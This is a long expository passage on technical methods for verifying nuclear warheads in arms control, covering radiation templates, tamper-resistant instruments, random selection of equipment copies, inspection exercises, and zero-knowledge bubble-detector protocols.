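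Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee avoids this problem by sending radiation into the object. Its Nuclear Materials Identification System has a californium source on one side of the container and detectors on the other. Mullens, Mattingly and colleagues explain in *Automated Template Matching Method for NMIS at the Y-12 National Security Complex* that the instrument records how long radiation takes to reach the detectors after each californium atom splits. Gamma rays arrive first, then fast neutrons, then slower neutrons and the products of any splitting inside the object. About 100 million californium atoms split in a few minutes, producing a detailed timing pattern.

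In a blind test, the Oak Ridge instrument correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and components, according to the National Research Council. Staff at Y-12, the uranium weapons plant in Oak Ridge, have also used it for routine work. *Active neutron interrogation for verification of storage of weapons components* describes checks on 512 containers, with up to 32 checked in an eight-hour shift, and reports that the method could detect when 4% of the fissile material was missing. In 1999, Y-12 received three uranium components from another site and compared their signatures with those measured before shipment, according to *NMIS Experience for Facility-to-Facility Transfer* by Chiang, Mattingly and colleagues.

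These results are impressive, but they all come from one state checking its own property. Yan and Glaser found no sign that anyone had combined the instrument with an information barrier. It would need one because the timing pattern contains information about the mass and shape of the parts. The neutron source and more complex electronics would also make it harder to authenticate than TRIS.

### Choosing the golden warhead

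This method works only if the reference item is genuine. If the host supplies a dummy for the first measurement, TRIS, working as designed, will accept every identical dummy after it and reject the real warheads. The signature on the template shows only that nobody has altered the record since the two sides made it, not that the first item was genuine. Specialists use the term *initialisation problem* for the difficulty of confirming that the first item is what the host says it is.

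The usual answer is to let the inspector choose the reference item at random from weapons the host has deployed on missiles. *Verifying the Authenticity of Nuclear Warheads Without Revealing Sensitive Design Information* (1991), a paper for a workshop in Moscow, proposed taking a fingerprint from a small random sample at an initial inspection. A state has a strong reason not to put dummies on its deployed missiles, because it relies on them to deter attack, and it can't predict which weapons the inspector will pick.

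Suppose a host has replaced one in ten warheads of some type with dummies. If the inspector picks one item as the reference, there is a 10% chance that it is a dummy. If the inspector picks three and checks them against one another, the chance that all three are dummies falls to 0.1%, and there is a 27% chance of drawing a mix of warheads and dummies, which would expose the cheating. For an even chance that a single pick is a dummy, the host would have to give up half its deployed warheads of that type and put dummies in their place.

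Picking a warhead at random helps only if the warhead that reaches the detector is the one the inspector chose. Tewell suggests measuring the warhead when the crew takes it off the missile. If it has to travel first, someone must watch the container or seal it. A reference model in an AI check would need similar protection against a swap.

If the host keeps a type of warhead only in storage, the inspector cannot get a reference item by picking one at random from a missile. The National Research Council describes a weaker alternative in which the host presents several weapons and the inspector chooses one. The host could hide the real weapons and present only fakes. The council thought it unlikely that a state would replace an entire type in this way, but it recommended also testing the reference item's attributes, which would make a convincing dummy harder to build.

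### Showing the inspector part of the template

Because TRIS stores its template electronically and signs it as a whole, the inspector never sees any of it. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) proposed a template that the host could reveal in stages.

The host first measures one of its warheads in private and sorts the gamma-ray counts into 12 energy groups, each 250 keV wide. It punches the 12 numbers into a paper card and adds filler digits of its choice. A card reader calculates a hash of the whole card, and the inspector writes it down. This hash is a *commitment*, which fixes the numbers without revealing them. Any change to the card would produce a different hash. Without the filler, the inspector could try plausible sets of 12 counts until one gave the right hash.

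The inspector then chooses a reference item, perhaps straight from a missile, and the instrument compares it with the card. If they match, both sides accept the card for later inspections. The host gains nothing by punching false numbers into the card, because the card has to match a warhead the inspector picked. At every later inspection, the reader displays the hash again, and the inspector checks that it hasn't changed.

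Glaser and colleagues tested the comparison on a 4.5 kg plutonium ball. Their statistic sums the squared differences without dividing by the number of groups, and they set the limit at 30, which a genuine item should exceed about once in a thousand measurements. The ball passed all 100 measurements. Real warheads of one type differ slightly, so their scores would vary more. Repeated measurements of the same ball also can't show how often a different object would pass.

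The host reveals part of the template by covering the card with a mask that has holes over the digits both sides have agreed to show. Each count takes up 24 binary digits. If the first 11 are all zero, the count is below 8,192, so the inspector learns an upper limit but not the count itself. Such limits could help confirm a bound on the plutonium mass. Another mask shows the whole count in the group where the thorium calibration peak dominates. Both sides know roughly what that count should be, so the inspector has a better chance of noticing if the host has hidden a radioactive source nearby to upset the calibration.

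If the two sides later agree to reveal more, they only have to cut a new mask, because the card and its hash stay the same. A state that published its whole template would no longer need an information barrier, but Glaser and colleagues don't judge how likely a state is to do that. Even their 12 broad groups would normally count as highly sensitive for a real warhead, and a host can't take back a number it has shown. Limits on several groups might also reveal more together than separately, as Norway and the United Kingdom found with replies that were harmless individually.

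### When to use attributes and when to use templates

Templates suit a treaty that covers many warheads of a few types. One reference item can serve for a hundred identical warheads, and the comparison is much harder to fool than a test for 500 grams of plutonium. A treaty that covers every warhead in an arsenal would require a reference for each type. It might require more templates if containers differ, since Y-12 makes a separate one for each pairing of component and container. Yan and Glaser report broad agreement that attributes work better when items differ in type but share features.

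Attributes are also easier to recheck. If an inspector doubts the instrument, the host can measure an unclassified source again, as the Americans did at Los Alamos. If the two sides lose a template or begin to distrust it, they need another warhead that both accept as genuine, which may be impossible to find once the host has dismantled that type. According to Yan and Glaser, laboratories turned to attributes in the 1990s partly because they were concerned about the sensitivity of stored templates. Some later methods avoid that risk by never recording the signature.

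Neither method can establish where a warhead came from. AWE pointed out that an object can be a legitimate warhead without belonging to the stockpile the treaty is meant to reduce. To establish a warhead's origin, inspectors need records and seals that follow each weapon from its base to the dismantlement plant.

The National Research Council expected that high confidence would probably require both attribute tests and template comparisons, and the two fit together quite well. The inspector could pick a deployed warhead at random, test its attributes and then make it the template for its type. The attribute thresholds could stay loose enough to protect the design, because to become the template, a dummy would have to meet them and also be on a missile when the inspector chose.

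## Making one instrument that both sides can trust

Attribute and template instruments are useful only if both sides believe the result. The host fears a hidden part that leaks data, such as a transmitter or a memory chip that stores the spectrum, while the inspector fears a hidden switch that turns the light green whatever is in the container. The side that supplies the device has the best chance to add such a part, so the other side has good reason to be suspicious.

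If the other side can open the device to check it, it can also alter it. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, call the host's certification "a prime opportunity for tampering". Under New START, inspectors who wanted to use their own neutron detectors had to send copies to the host country 30 days before an inspection. The host could partly dismantle the equipment during an eight-hour examination, with the inspectors present, and it stored the equipment between uses. The inspectors mostly checked only that the detectors responded to a radioactive source. This was probably adequate for a treaty that used detectors mainly to confirm that objects were not nuclear. A host would have much more to gain from tampering if the measurement decided whether a warhead was genuine.

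MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, sum up the conflict as "Who gets it last?" An inspector who has authenticated a device doesn't want the host to touch it again, and the host has the same objection to the inspector once it has certified the device, but only one of them can handle it last.

The information barrier makes authentication harder still. MacArthur, Hauck and Smith (2013), in *Confirmation of Nuclear Treaty Limited Items*, point out that the barrier also prevents the inspector from seeing any data that could confirm the host's declaration. They add that each state in a two-sided treaty must consider how any proposed check would affect it as host. A state that wants to take a rival's instrument home for study must let the rival do the same.

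### A fake that a software check would miss

Vavrek and colleagues built a tampered system to show how a host might cheat. Their detector's software used a common open-source library to copy and save data. They replaced functions in the library while the analysis program was running, without changing the program itself. In one attack, the altered software duplicated a random 10% of the gamma-ray readings, only during the hours when the host expected an inspection. The host could then remove 10% of the nuclear material from each weapon and keep it. If the radiation fell in proportion, the detector would record 90% of the usual count plus a tenth of that, or 99% of the usual count.

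A hash of the analysis program would not reveal this attack, because the program has not changed. TRIS therefore hashes all its stored firmware, but those hashes do not cover the detector.

As a remedy, Vavrek and colleagues propose testing the whole system at once. Before handing over the equipment, the inspector runs it through a secret, random series of settings, including abnormal ones such as unusual detector voltages, and records the spectra. After the host returns the equipment, the inspector repeats the series and compares the two sets of spectra with a chi-square test. In trials with a sodium iodide detector and a caesium source, this method detected both kinds of tampering the team tried.

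This method would miss malicious code that deleted itself before the second test, so the team suggests also running the series just before the warhead measurement, if the treaty allows it. The method does not reassure the host about leaks. It also requires the host to return a device that has just measured a warhead, which many hosts would probably refuse.

### Designing together and choosing copies at random

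MacArthur, Hauck and Thron propose a procedure that avoids the argument over who gets the last turn with the instrument. The two sides design it together, and the host certifies several identical copies. The inspector then randomly picks one copy for the inspection and at least one more to take home and dismantle. Any copy taken home has never measured a warhead, so it holds no secrets. The host keeps the copy used in the inspection, which the inspector trusts because an identical, randomly chosen copy passed examination.

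When both sides design an instrument together, neither has to accept a sealed device from the other. Britain and Norway designed their plutonium instrument this way. Plant (2019), in *The Disarmament Laboratory*, judges that the project's main problem was building equipment both sides could trust, with detecting the plutonium secondary. The partners ended the project in 2016 by publishing the complete design, software and performance data. By 2015 the United States and Britain were also jointly designing a radiation monitor for doorways, for the same reason. However, agreeing on a design does not show that the instrument in use matches it, and random selection is meant to address this problem.

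The odds depend on how many copies the cheating side needs to get through. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, describe a version in which the inspector supplies n copies and the host destroys and examines all but two. There are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs of survivors. If the inspector has tampered with two copies, only one of those pairs contains both, so:

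P(both tampered copies survive) = 2 / [n(n − 1)]

With ten copies there are 45 pairs, and the chance is 2.2%. Kowitt and colleagues give this formula as the limit on undetected substitution for their own instrument. It applies when a cheat needs both surviving copies. But a host that fears a hidden transmitter has to worry about a single bad copy, which survives if it is one of the two that the host leaves intact:

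P(one tampered copy survives) = 2 / n

With ten copies this is 20%, nine times the first figure. The table shows how both chances fall as the number of copies grows.

| Copies supplied | Two tampered, both survive | One tampered, it survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2% | 20% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 50 | 0.08% | 4% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 2% |

Reducing the risk from a single bad copy to 2% therefore means building a hundred instruments and destroying 98 of them. That may be affordable for a simple circuit board but hardly for a germanium detector. Still, an inspecting state that plants one transmitter among ten copies has an 80% chance of being caught with physical evidence, and many states would not take that risk.

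The Los Alamos procedure reverses the positions, because the host has had all the copies and the inspector does the examining. Suppose there are ten copies and the inspector takes one home to examine. The host does best by tampering with five, which gives a 5/10 × 5/9, or 28%, chance that the inspector uses a tampered copy and examines a clean one. If the inspector takes four home, the host does best by tampering with two, and the chance falls to 11%. The inspector should therefore insist on examining several copies.

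All these figures assume that an examination always finds the tampering. If the supplier has built the same flaw into every copy, comparing the copies will not reveal it, so the examiner has to check them against the agreed design. Both sides must also keep every copy in view or under seal until the selection is complete, and the chosen copy after that. MacArthur and colleagues warn that this can be cumbersome and expensive.

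Britain and Norway tried random selection in December 2010, using seals for a warhead container. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors During Warhead Dismantlement Verification*, the host offered a batch of seals of an agreed type and the inspectors picked two sets. They took one set away to destroy and analyse. The host carried the other to the container in a clear plastic bag so that the inspectors could watch it. The selection went smoothly, but both sides lost sight of the seals at some points on the way, and in a real inspection someone could have swapped them then.

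### Processors old enough to check

Examining a copy is useful only if the examiner can tell what is inside it. A modern chip may have millions of components about 50 nanometres across, which are too small for ordinary X-ray imaging to show. Earlier barriers often relied on such chips and on commercial software; one American attribute system ran a version of Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, concluded that after thirty years of work no barrier had satisfied both the host and the inspector. The host would have to accept the barrier's use on classified items, and the inspector would need high confidence in the result, which might require access to the equipment afterwards.

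One information barrier uses the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s with 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in today's processors. Enthusiasts have photographed the 6502 and reconstructed its full circuit, and one group has built a working copy out of separate transistors, so an examiner would know what to look for. The chip is also so old that its makers could hardly have planned a hidden switch for a warhead instrument that nobody had yet designed.

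The prototype is an Apple IIe home computer with two added circuit cards, one to power a sodium iodide detector and one to turn its pulses into numbers. The program is about 4,000 bytes, short enough for a person to read in full. It sorts the gamma rays into 12 energy groups and compares them with a template. Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt source to stand in for the genuine item, and added a weak caesium source to it to make the fake. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of chi-square scores were clearly separate. At the count rates they expect in an inspection, a measurement would take two or three minutes.

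This shows that a very simple computer can do the calculation, though nobody has yet shown that a given 6502 is genuine. A cheat could put a modern chip in an old casing. Kütt and Glaser suggest comparing the chip with the known circuit by high-resolution X-ray microscopy, or finding evidence of its age. The detector's power supply and the converter that digitises its pulses need checking too. Philippe and d'Errico (2020) warn in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* that hardware can be manipulated below the level of the transistor, so even a correct circuit diagram may not be enough.

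### A circuit with no software

Other laboratories have tried to do without a processor. *Passive high explosive neutron inspection (PHENIX)* (Chichester, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes an instrument from Idaho National Laboratory that checks whether high explosive is next to plutonium. Neutrons from the plutonium make hydrogen and nitrogen in the explosive emit gamma rays at known energies. An analog circuit, which handles pulses as varying voltages without converting them into numbers, blocks signals from gamma rays outside narrow windows around those energies. The operators can view the full spectrum while calibrating with a harmless object, but they unplug the cable that carries this spectrum before measuring a weapon.

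The team tested the circuit with a 195-gram plutonium disk, extra neutron sources and mock explosive. The circuit hid the plutonium's features, but some counts still appeared outside the agreed windows. The team thought imperfect window settings were partly responsible but did not fully understand the cause. A host would want a better explanation before allowing the circuit near a warhead. Pulses that passed the circuit also went to a multichannel analyser, a digital instrument that both sides would still have to trust.

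Kowitt and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, removed the digital stage as well. Their circuit has about 500 separate parts, such as resistors, capacitors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or test individually. It measures neutrons that have passed through the object. A generator fires 5,000 pulses of neutrons a second at a detector about two metres away. Slower neutrons arrive later, so their arrival time gives their energy. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs 8.8-electronvolt neutrons, which take about 56 microseconds to reach the detector, so fewer of them arrive when there is more uranium-235 in the beam.

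The circuit works as follows:

- When a neutron pulse ends, a capacitor starts to charge at a steady rate, so its voltage shows how much time has passed.
- Two comparators, circuits that switch at a set voltage, open a gate at 54 microseconds and close it at 58.
- While the gate is shut, an amplifier sends the detector's signals to ground. While it is open, the signals pass to the next stage.
- That stage selects pulses of the size that neutrons produce and rejects most of those from gamma rays.
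- A counter shows the total in binary on a row of lights, and the operator times the run with a stopwatch.

Before the measurement, the operators set the window with an oscilloscope, which they then disconnect. The detector's raw signals reach only the 15 parts of the gated amplifier. The host can focus its search for leaks on those parts, because the later stages carry only pulses that both sides have agreed to count. The inspector also has to check the other parts, since a false counter could produce any result.

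The operators also count neutrons between 95 and 105 microseconds, where neither uranium-235 nor uranium-238 absorbs strongly. They divide the first rate by the second to guard against a fake made of a material that absorbs neutrons of all energies, which would lower both rates.

In the test, the genuine item was a 0.7 mm foil of uranium enriched to 91.7%, and the fake was a 2 mm plate of depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235. The team placed a second uranium foil in front of the genuine item to mask its exact composition. The table gives the ratios from the three days of measurements.

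| Day | Enriched uranium | Depleted uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September | 0.372 ± 0.024 and 0.366 ± 0.017 | not measured |
| 3 September | 0.388 ± 0.014 and 0.390 ± 0.013 | 0.453 ± 0.019 |
| 4 September | 0.374 ± 0.010 | 0.482 ± 0.016 |

The combined data from 2 and 4 September give a ratio of 0.372 ± 0.008 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 ± 0.016 for the depleted. The gap of 0.110 is about six times its standard error of 0.018, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The team's check with a digital recorder gave similar ratios, 0.362 and 0.489. On 4 September the enriched item took about two hours of counting and the depleted one about 75 minutes.

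The team left 3 September out of this result because the neutron generator was unstable. That day's figures differ by only about three standard errors. The team corrected for the drift by counting all the detected pulses with a digital recorder, and the ratios became 0.382 and 0.465. They plan to add a parallel analog channel for this purpose. Excluding a bad day is reasonable in a laboratory, but the parties to a treaty would need to agree on a rule for exclusions in advance. Otherwise, a host could blame the generator whenever an item failed.

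The experiment shows that the circuit can tell two very different pieces of uranium apart. The objects were flat and simple, whereas a warhead's complicated shape would produce a more complicated pattern of absorption. The team expects the method to work on plutonium with different time windows, but had none to test. It also did not test a fake with the right material in the wrong shape.

Kowitt and colleagues also leave the certification procedure to later work, including how many parts the host should destroy and how often it should repeat the checks. A cheat could tamper with the detector, its power supply, the cables or the neutron generator, which are not among the 500 parts. A cheat could also substitute a part on the board during manufacture or shipping. The circuit still reduces the search to a few hundred visible components, a large improvement on a chip with millions.

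### When the inspectors arrive

A trustworthy instrument still has to operate inside a weapons plant, where the host controls the doors, escorts and timetable. Arrangements called *managed access* let inspectors in without exposing the plant's other secrets. The host may cover equipment with sheets, keep inspectors on marked paths or search them on the way out.

The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* (2015) describes how two sites handled visitors' questions. At Burghfield in England in 2002, briefed staff talked to the American visitors, at some risk of saying too much. At Pantex in 2006, staff read prepared answers, which protected information but at first made the British visitors less confident in what they heard and unsure whether they were meeting real employees.

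In December 2010, the UK and Norway tested the seals in an exercise at a British weapons site, which showed how far security could undermine an inspection. British specialists played the host, Torland, and Norwegians played the inspectors. The planners told the host team to put security first and not to volunteer help. The Norwegians wanted to learn how a warhead would move through a storage building and how someone might secretly remove material from it.

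Torland refused to provide maps or building plans. It allowed two visits of up to 75 minutes, with four inspectors each time. The inspectors thought the 75 minutes covered only time in the room with the container, but Torland counted all time in the building, so putting on protective clothing used up much of it. The inspectors had to stay on fixed walkways, and Torland supplied and operated all the equipment. It would not say how the container was made, so the inspectors couldn't judge how well a seal or a radiation detector would work on it.

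The inspectors left without identifying the possible diversion routes, the ways material could leave the building unnoticed. They completed their formal tasks and no instrument failed, but they had little confidence in the results. The Initiative contrasts this with the more cooperative exercises of 2008 and 2009, which left inspectors more confident, and credits a helpful host for part of the difference. The comparison is loose because the site, the security rules and the teams' roles had also changed. According to Plant, Norwegian participants later called this exercise a turning point because it convinced them that the security problems their British partners had described were real.

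The United States and Britain ran a larger exercise in 2010 and 2011, described in *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016). The Americans played Tachonia, the monitoring state, and the British played Avalonia, which had a warhead to dismantle. The teams spent 18 months negotiating the treaty, equipment and procedures. In November 2011, at Burghfield, they dismantled a realistic mock-up with real nuclear material and simulated explosives. They surrounded the work area with cameras, seals, tamper-revealing panels and radiation monitors to make it hard to remove anything unseen.

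The two teams nevertheless clashed over authentication, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, which draws on Hauck and Russell's review. The inspectors did not expect to have to explain why they wanted a particular test or distrusted a particular device. The hosts expected an equal say, partly because a badly run test could make an honest state appear to be cheating. The inspectors found the hosts' questions "intrusive and controlling". When they dismissed the questions, the hosts began to doubt that the inspectors sincerely wanted to cooperate.

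Each side had a reasonable case. Explaining every test in advance tells a dishonest host what to prepare for, but without that explanation an honest host has no protection against a mistaken accusation. The two sides were also close allies whose governments have been able to exchange classified warhead information since 1958, so rival states would probably find this argument much harder to settle.

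Norway and the United Kingdom concluded from their exercises that inspectors should have little to negotiate during an inspection, and that only agreed, unambiguous procedures can protect the inspection if either side becomes less cooperative. For authentication, those procedures would need to specify which tests the inspector may run without giving a reason, which tests the host may watch, and what happens to a device that fails.

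## Comparing objects without recording the secret

A conventional information barrier measures something secret and then hides it. TRIS keeps a weapon's signature in a sealed case, and even an analog circuit without software has to handle the detector's raw signals. In 2012, Glaser, Barak and Goldston, from Princeton University and Microsoft, suggested never measuring the secret at all in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. They took the idea from cryptography, where a *zero-knowledge proof* shows someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

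### Two bags of marbles

In their example, Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles. She wants to convince Bob that the numbers are equal without revealing the number. In private, she prepares ten pairs of buckets. She puts the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of a pair, and uses a new number for each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts the marbles in each bucket.

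Suppose each bag holds 40 marbles and each of the last two buckets already held 713. Bob counts 753 in both. He can't tell whether that is 713 plus 40 or 690 plus 63, so he learns that the bags match and almost nothing more. If the bags held 40 and 45, Alice could pass only by preparing a pair of buckets that differed by five and hoping Bob left that pair uncounted. She would have a 10% chance of succeeding. Preparing two bad pairs wouldn't help, because Bob would count at least one of them. They can repeat the procedure until the chance that Alice cheats undetected is small enough for Bob.

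The proof works because Alice commits to the buckets before Bob makes a random choice. Cryptographers developed such proofs in the 1980s for digital data. In principle, they can confirm the result of any computation, including one by an AI model, though this often takes a lot of computing time. The Princeton team had to find a version for a solid object.

### Filling the detectors in advance

The best-known version, by the same three researchers, is *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, published in *Nature* in 2014. It replaces the marbles with bubbles. A bubble detector is a glass tube of gel containing thousands of droplets that are hot enough to boil but have not yet boiled. A fast neutron can make a droplet expand into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in the gel, so a second exposure adds to the first. The detector has no electronics that either side could tamper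 with.

An array of these detectors behind a warhead acts like the pixels of an X-ray film. A generator fires neutrons through the warhead, and the detectors behind its denser parts collect fewer bubbles. The result would be a picture of the warhead's interior. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, explain how to prevent that picture from ever forming:

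1. The two sides agree on a total, N, which is the number of bubbles a detector would collect with nothing in the beam.
2. The inspector picks a reference warhead, perhaps from a deployed missile. It travels under seal to the test site, where the host also presents a warhead for dismantlement.
3. The inspector announces how the containers should face the beam and which detector positions to use.
4. The host knows from private measurements that a genuine warhead should add T bubbles at a given position. Out of the inspector's sight, it exposes two detectors to neutrons until each has about N − T bubbles, then covers them.
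5. The inspector chooses which of the two detectors goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the other one.
6. The operators expose both warheads to the same number of neutrons.
7. The two sides count the bubbles. If both warheads are genuine, every detector has about N.

In effect, the host loads a photographic negative of its warhead into the array, and the exposure adds the positive, leaving a uniform grey. In the 2012 version, the host loaded both detectors with the same random number, as Alice did, and the inspector compared the results. The later version is easier to judge because both sides know the correct total in advance.

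### Why the total reveals nothing

*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, a talk Glaser and Goldston gave at Los Alamos in 2015, used N = 5,000 in its simulations. Suppose a genuine warhead adds 1,000 bubbles at one position and 3,000 at another, where less material is in the way. The host preloads about 4,000 at the first position and 2,000 at the second, so both end up near 5,000, a number the inspector already knew.

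The random scatter in the counts must not reveal anything either. Neutrons arrive at random, so the number of bubbles follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. If the host loaded exactly 4,000 bubbles at the first position, only the 1,000 from the exposure would vary, and the totals would scatter by about 32. If it loaded exactly 2,000 at the second, the 3,000 from the exposure would vary, and the totals would scatter by about 55. An inspector who saw enough measurements could infer the design from the scatter.

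The preload therefore has to be random too, which it will be if the host makes it with neutrons. The chance that a detector ends up with k bubbles is then:

P(k) = Σⱼ [e^−(N−T) × (N−T)^j / j!] × [e^−T × T^(k−j) / (k−j)!] = e^−N × N^k / k!

The first bracket is the chance that the preload contains j bubbles, and the second is the chance that the exposure adds the rest. T cancels when we add up all the ways to reach k. The total therefore has a mean of N and a standard deviation of √N, or about 71 here, whatever is inside the warhead. The inspector could have produced the same kind of numbers with a random number generator, without measuring the warhead.

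A fake still changes the totals. If a position that should add 1,000 bubbles adds 1,300, the total is about 5,300 instead of 5,000, roughly four standard deviations too high. A single detector would be that far off by chance only about twice in 100,000 measurements, and a fake would usually change the counts in many detectors at once. In a simulation with N = 1,000, Glaser and colleagues replaced the tungsten rings of a test object with lead rings of the same size. With about 60 to 65 detectors, a simple test passed this fake less than 1% of the time, with the limit set so that 5% of genuine items would fail.

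### Cheating on the preload

A host with a fake warhead could try to preload a detector to match it. If the fake adds 1,300 bubbles, a preload of 3,700 brings the total to 5,000. But the reference warhead still needs a preload of 4,000, so the two detectors now differ, and the inspector chooses at random which detector to use on each warhead. If the inspector swaps them, the fake totals 5,300 and the reference 4,700. The host has a 1/2 chance of going undetected after one random choice and a 1/32 chance, about 3%, after five.

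Checking many warheads together takes less work than repeating a test on one pair. In *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Philippe, Barak and Glaser give the example of 25 warheads and one reference, with 26 preloads that the inspector assigns at random. If one warhead is a fake with its own matching preload, the inspector has a 1/26 chance of pairing the two, and so catches the host 96% of the time.

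That figure assumes that a mismatch always shows. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, allow for measurements that miss some mismatches. If there are n items, including the reference, and a mismatch escapes notice with probability β, then a cheating host's best chance is:

P(evasion) = 1/n + β × (1 − 1/n)

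With ten items and β = 0.1, this comes to 19%. The chance is the same whether the host fakes one warhead or all nine, because in both cases a single odd preload has to be matched with a single odd item. A host that intends to cheat might therefore fake all nine, and a 19% chance of keeping nine warheads could tempt some governments. Repeating the inspection with fresh preloads and fresh random choices would cut the chance to about 4%.

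The protocol protects a host's secrets only if the host follows it. When the negative and the positive don't match, the leftover image shows how the fake differs from the real warhead, which reveals some of the host's secrets. The Princeton team considers this a deterrent to cheating.

### The test with metal cubes

Philippe and colleagues tried the measurement at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. As stand-ins for warheads, they arranged two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in patterns under an aluminium hood. Steel stops more neutrons than aluminium, so each arrangement lets through a different pattern of neutrons. Seven bubble detectors stood in a row behind the hood, about 110 cm from the neutron source.

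The team photographed the tubes and counted the bubbles with software, correcting for bubbles hidden behind others. To limit this overlap, it kept each exposure to about four minutes and 120 bubbles, then added ten exposures for a total of N = 1,191. The score in the table is the squared difference between each detector's bubble count and N, divided by the expected variance and summed over the seven detectors. A genuine item should score about 7 on average.

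| Item under the hood | Score | Chance that a genuine item scores this high |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Pattern reversed left to right | 453 | less than one in a trillion |
| One steel cube added or removed | 133 and 88 | less than one in a trillion |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The genuine item produced a flat row of counts, and three of the four fakes stood out immediately. The fourth would have passed under a rule that fails only 1% of genuine items, so the team recommends a stricter limit or repeat tests for differences this small.

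The experiment tested whether the positive and the negative cancel, and they did, with about the expected noise. It did not test the inspector's choices, because every run used the correct preload. The team also used only one orientation, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, and its row of seven detectors recorded far less than a full image would. Testing a real warhead would require hundreds of positions, each with an accurate preload.

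### When an honest host makes a mistake

Specialists in cryptography, radiation detectors and arms control met at Sandia in September 2014 to look for weaknesses in the protocol. In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) were most concerned about errors during honest inspections. If the neutron generator failed, the detectors would contain only the preload, and anyone counting the bubbles would see the complete negative of the warhead. If the warhead stood slightly out of position, its edges would appear as lines of high and low counts. Errors too small to see in one measurement could add up over hundreds of measurements.

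Both teams suggest reducing the damage by shuffling the detectors before anyone counts them, so that the inspector sees the totals but not which position each came from. Glaser and Goldston also propose a commitment step, in which the operators photograph the detectors but leave the film undeveloped. The host then examines the detectors in private and releases them if all the counts are flat, and the inspector checks them against the developed photographs. This protects a careful host, but if a host withholds the detectors after a genuine accident, the inspector can't distinguish that from cheating.

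The Sandia panel thought the method resembled template matching more than a cryptographic proof, with the preload as the template. It could show that objects were identical, but not that they were warheads. If every container were empty, each exposure would add N bubbles to an empty detector, and every item would pass. The method therefore needs a golden warhead as much as TRIS does, and has the same initialisation problem. But the panel admired the inspector's last-minute choice and thought it could strengthen inspections with almost any kind of detector.

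Another weakness is that 14 MeV neutrons interact with uranium-235 and uranium-238 in much the same way, so a fake made of the wrong isotope could produce nearly the right image. The Princeton team proposes adding measurements with neutrons of about 300 keV. These are too slow to form bubbles in the detectors, but they split plutonium and uranium-235 atoms, which release faster neutrons that can form them. In a simulation, this method distinguished a ball of 93.7% plutonium-239 from one of 81.2%.

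### Foils of secret thickness

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used isotope-sensitive radiation from the start. Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues described the method in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), and Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian tested it in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017). The method relies on nuclear resonance fluorescence, in which a nucleus absorbs gamma rays very strongly at a few exact energies and then re-emits them. Each isotope has its own set of energies.

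In the MIT method, a beam with a wide range of gamma-ray energies passes through the warhead and strikes a foil behind it. Uranium-238 in the warhead absorbs gamma rays at specific energies. If the foil also contains uranium-238, it absorbs some of the remaining gamma rays at those energies and emits gamma rays in turn, which germanium detectors record as peaks in a spectrum. The more uranium-238 the warhead contains, the lower these peaks are. Thick lead shields block gamma rays that would otherwise travel directly from the warhead to the detectors.

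The host makes the foil and keeps its thickness secret. In simplified form, the height of a peak is:

A = K × e^(−μD) × g(X)

D is the thickness of the isotope in the warhead, μ is how strongly it absorbs, X is its thickness in the foil, and K depends on the beam and the detectors. The function g rises as the foil gets thicker. A thick warhead with a thick foil can produce the same peak as a thin warhead with a thin foil, so an inspector who knows neither can't work out D. But if the foil stays in place while a second warhead replaces the first, K and g(X) cancel:

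A₂ / A₁ = e^(−μ(D₂ − D₁))

The ratio is 1 if the warheads contain the same thickness of the isotope. The inspector repeats the comparison at random angles to catch fakes that have the right materials in the wrong shape. The host can use a new foil each time.

The team put 3.2 mm of depleted uranium between layers of plastic that stood in for explosive. The fake had lead instead of uranium, with the same mass per unit area to within 1%. Their spectra looked nearly identical at most energies, so an ordinary gamma-ray image would probably have missed the switch. But at uranium-238's energies, the lead fake differed from the template by 7.9 standard errors on one run and 9.8 on another. With twice the thickness of metal, an all-lead fake differed by 10.7 standard errors and a half-lead fake by 4.6. A genuine item measured again the next day differed by 1.7, which was below the team's alarm limit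 of 3 and mostly due to a change in the beam.

Each measurement took about an hour, but the objects were much thinner than a warhead. The team estimates that a purpose-built facility with 200 times the beam current and ten times as many detectors would cost about $5 million. It could check a uranium weapon in 15 to 20 minutes per angle, and the hardest plutonium design in about five hours.

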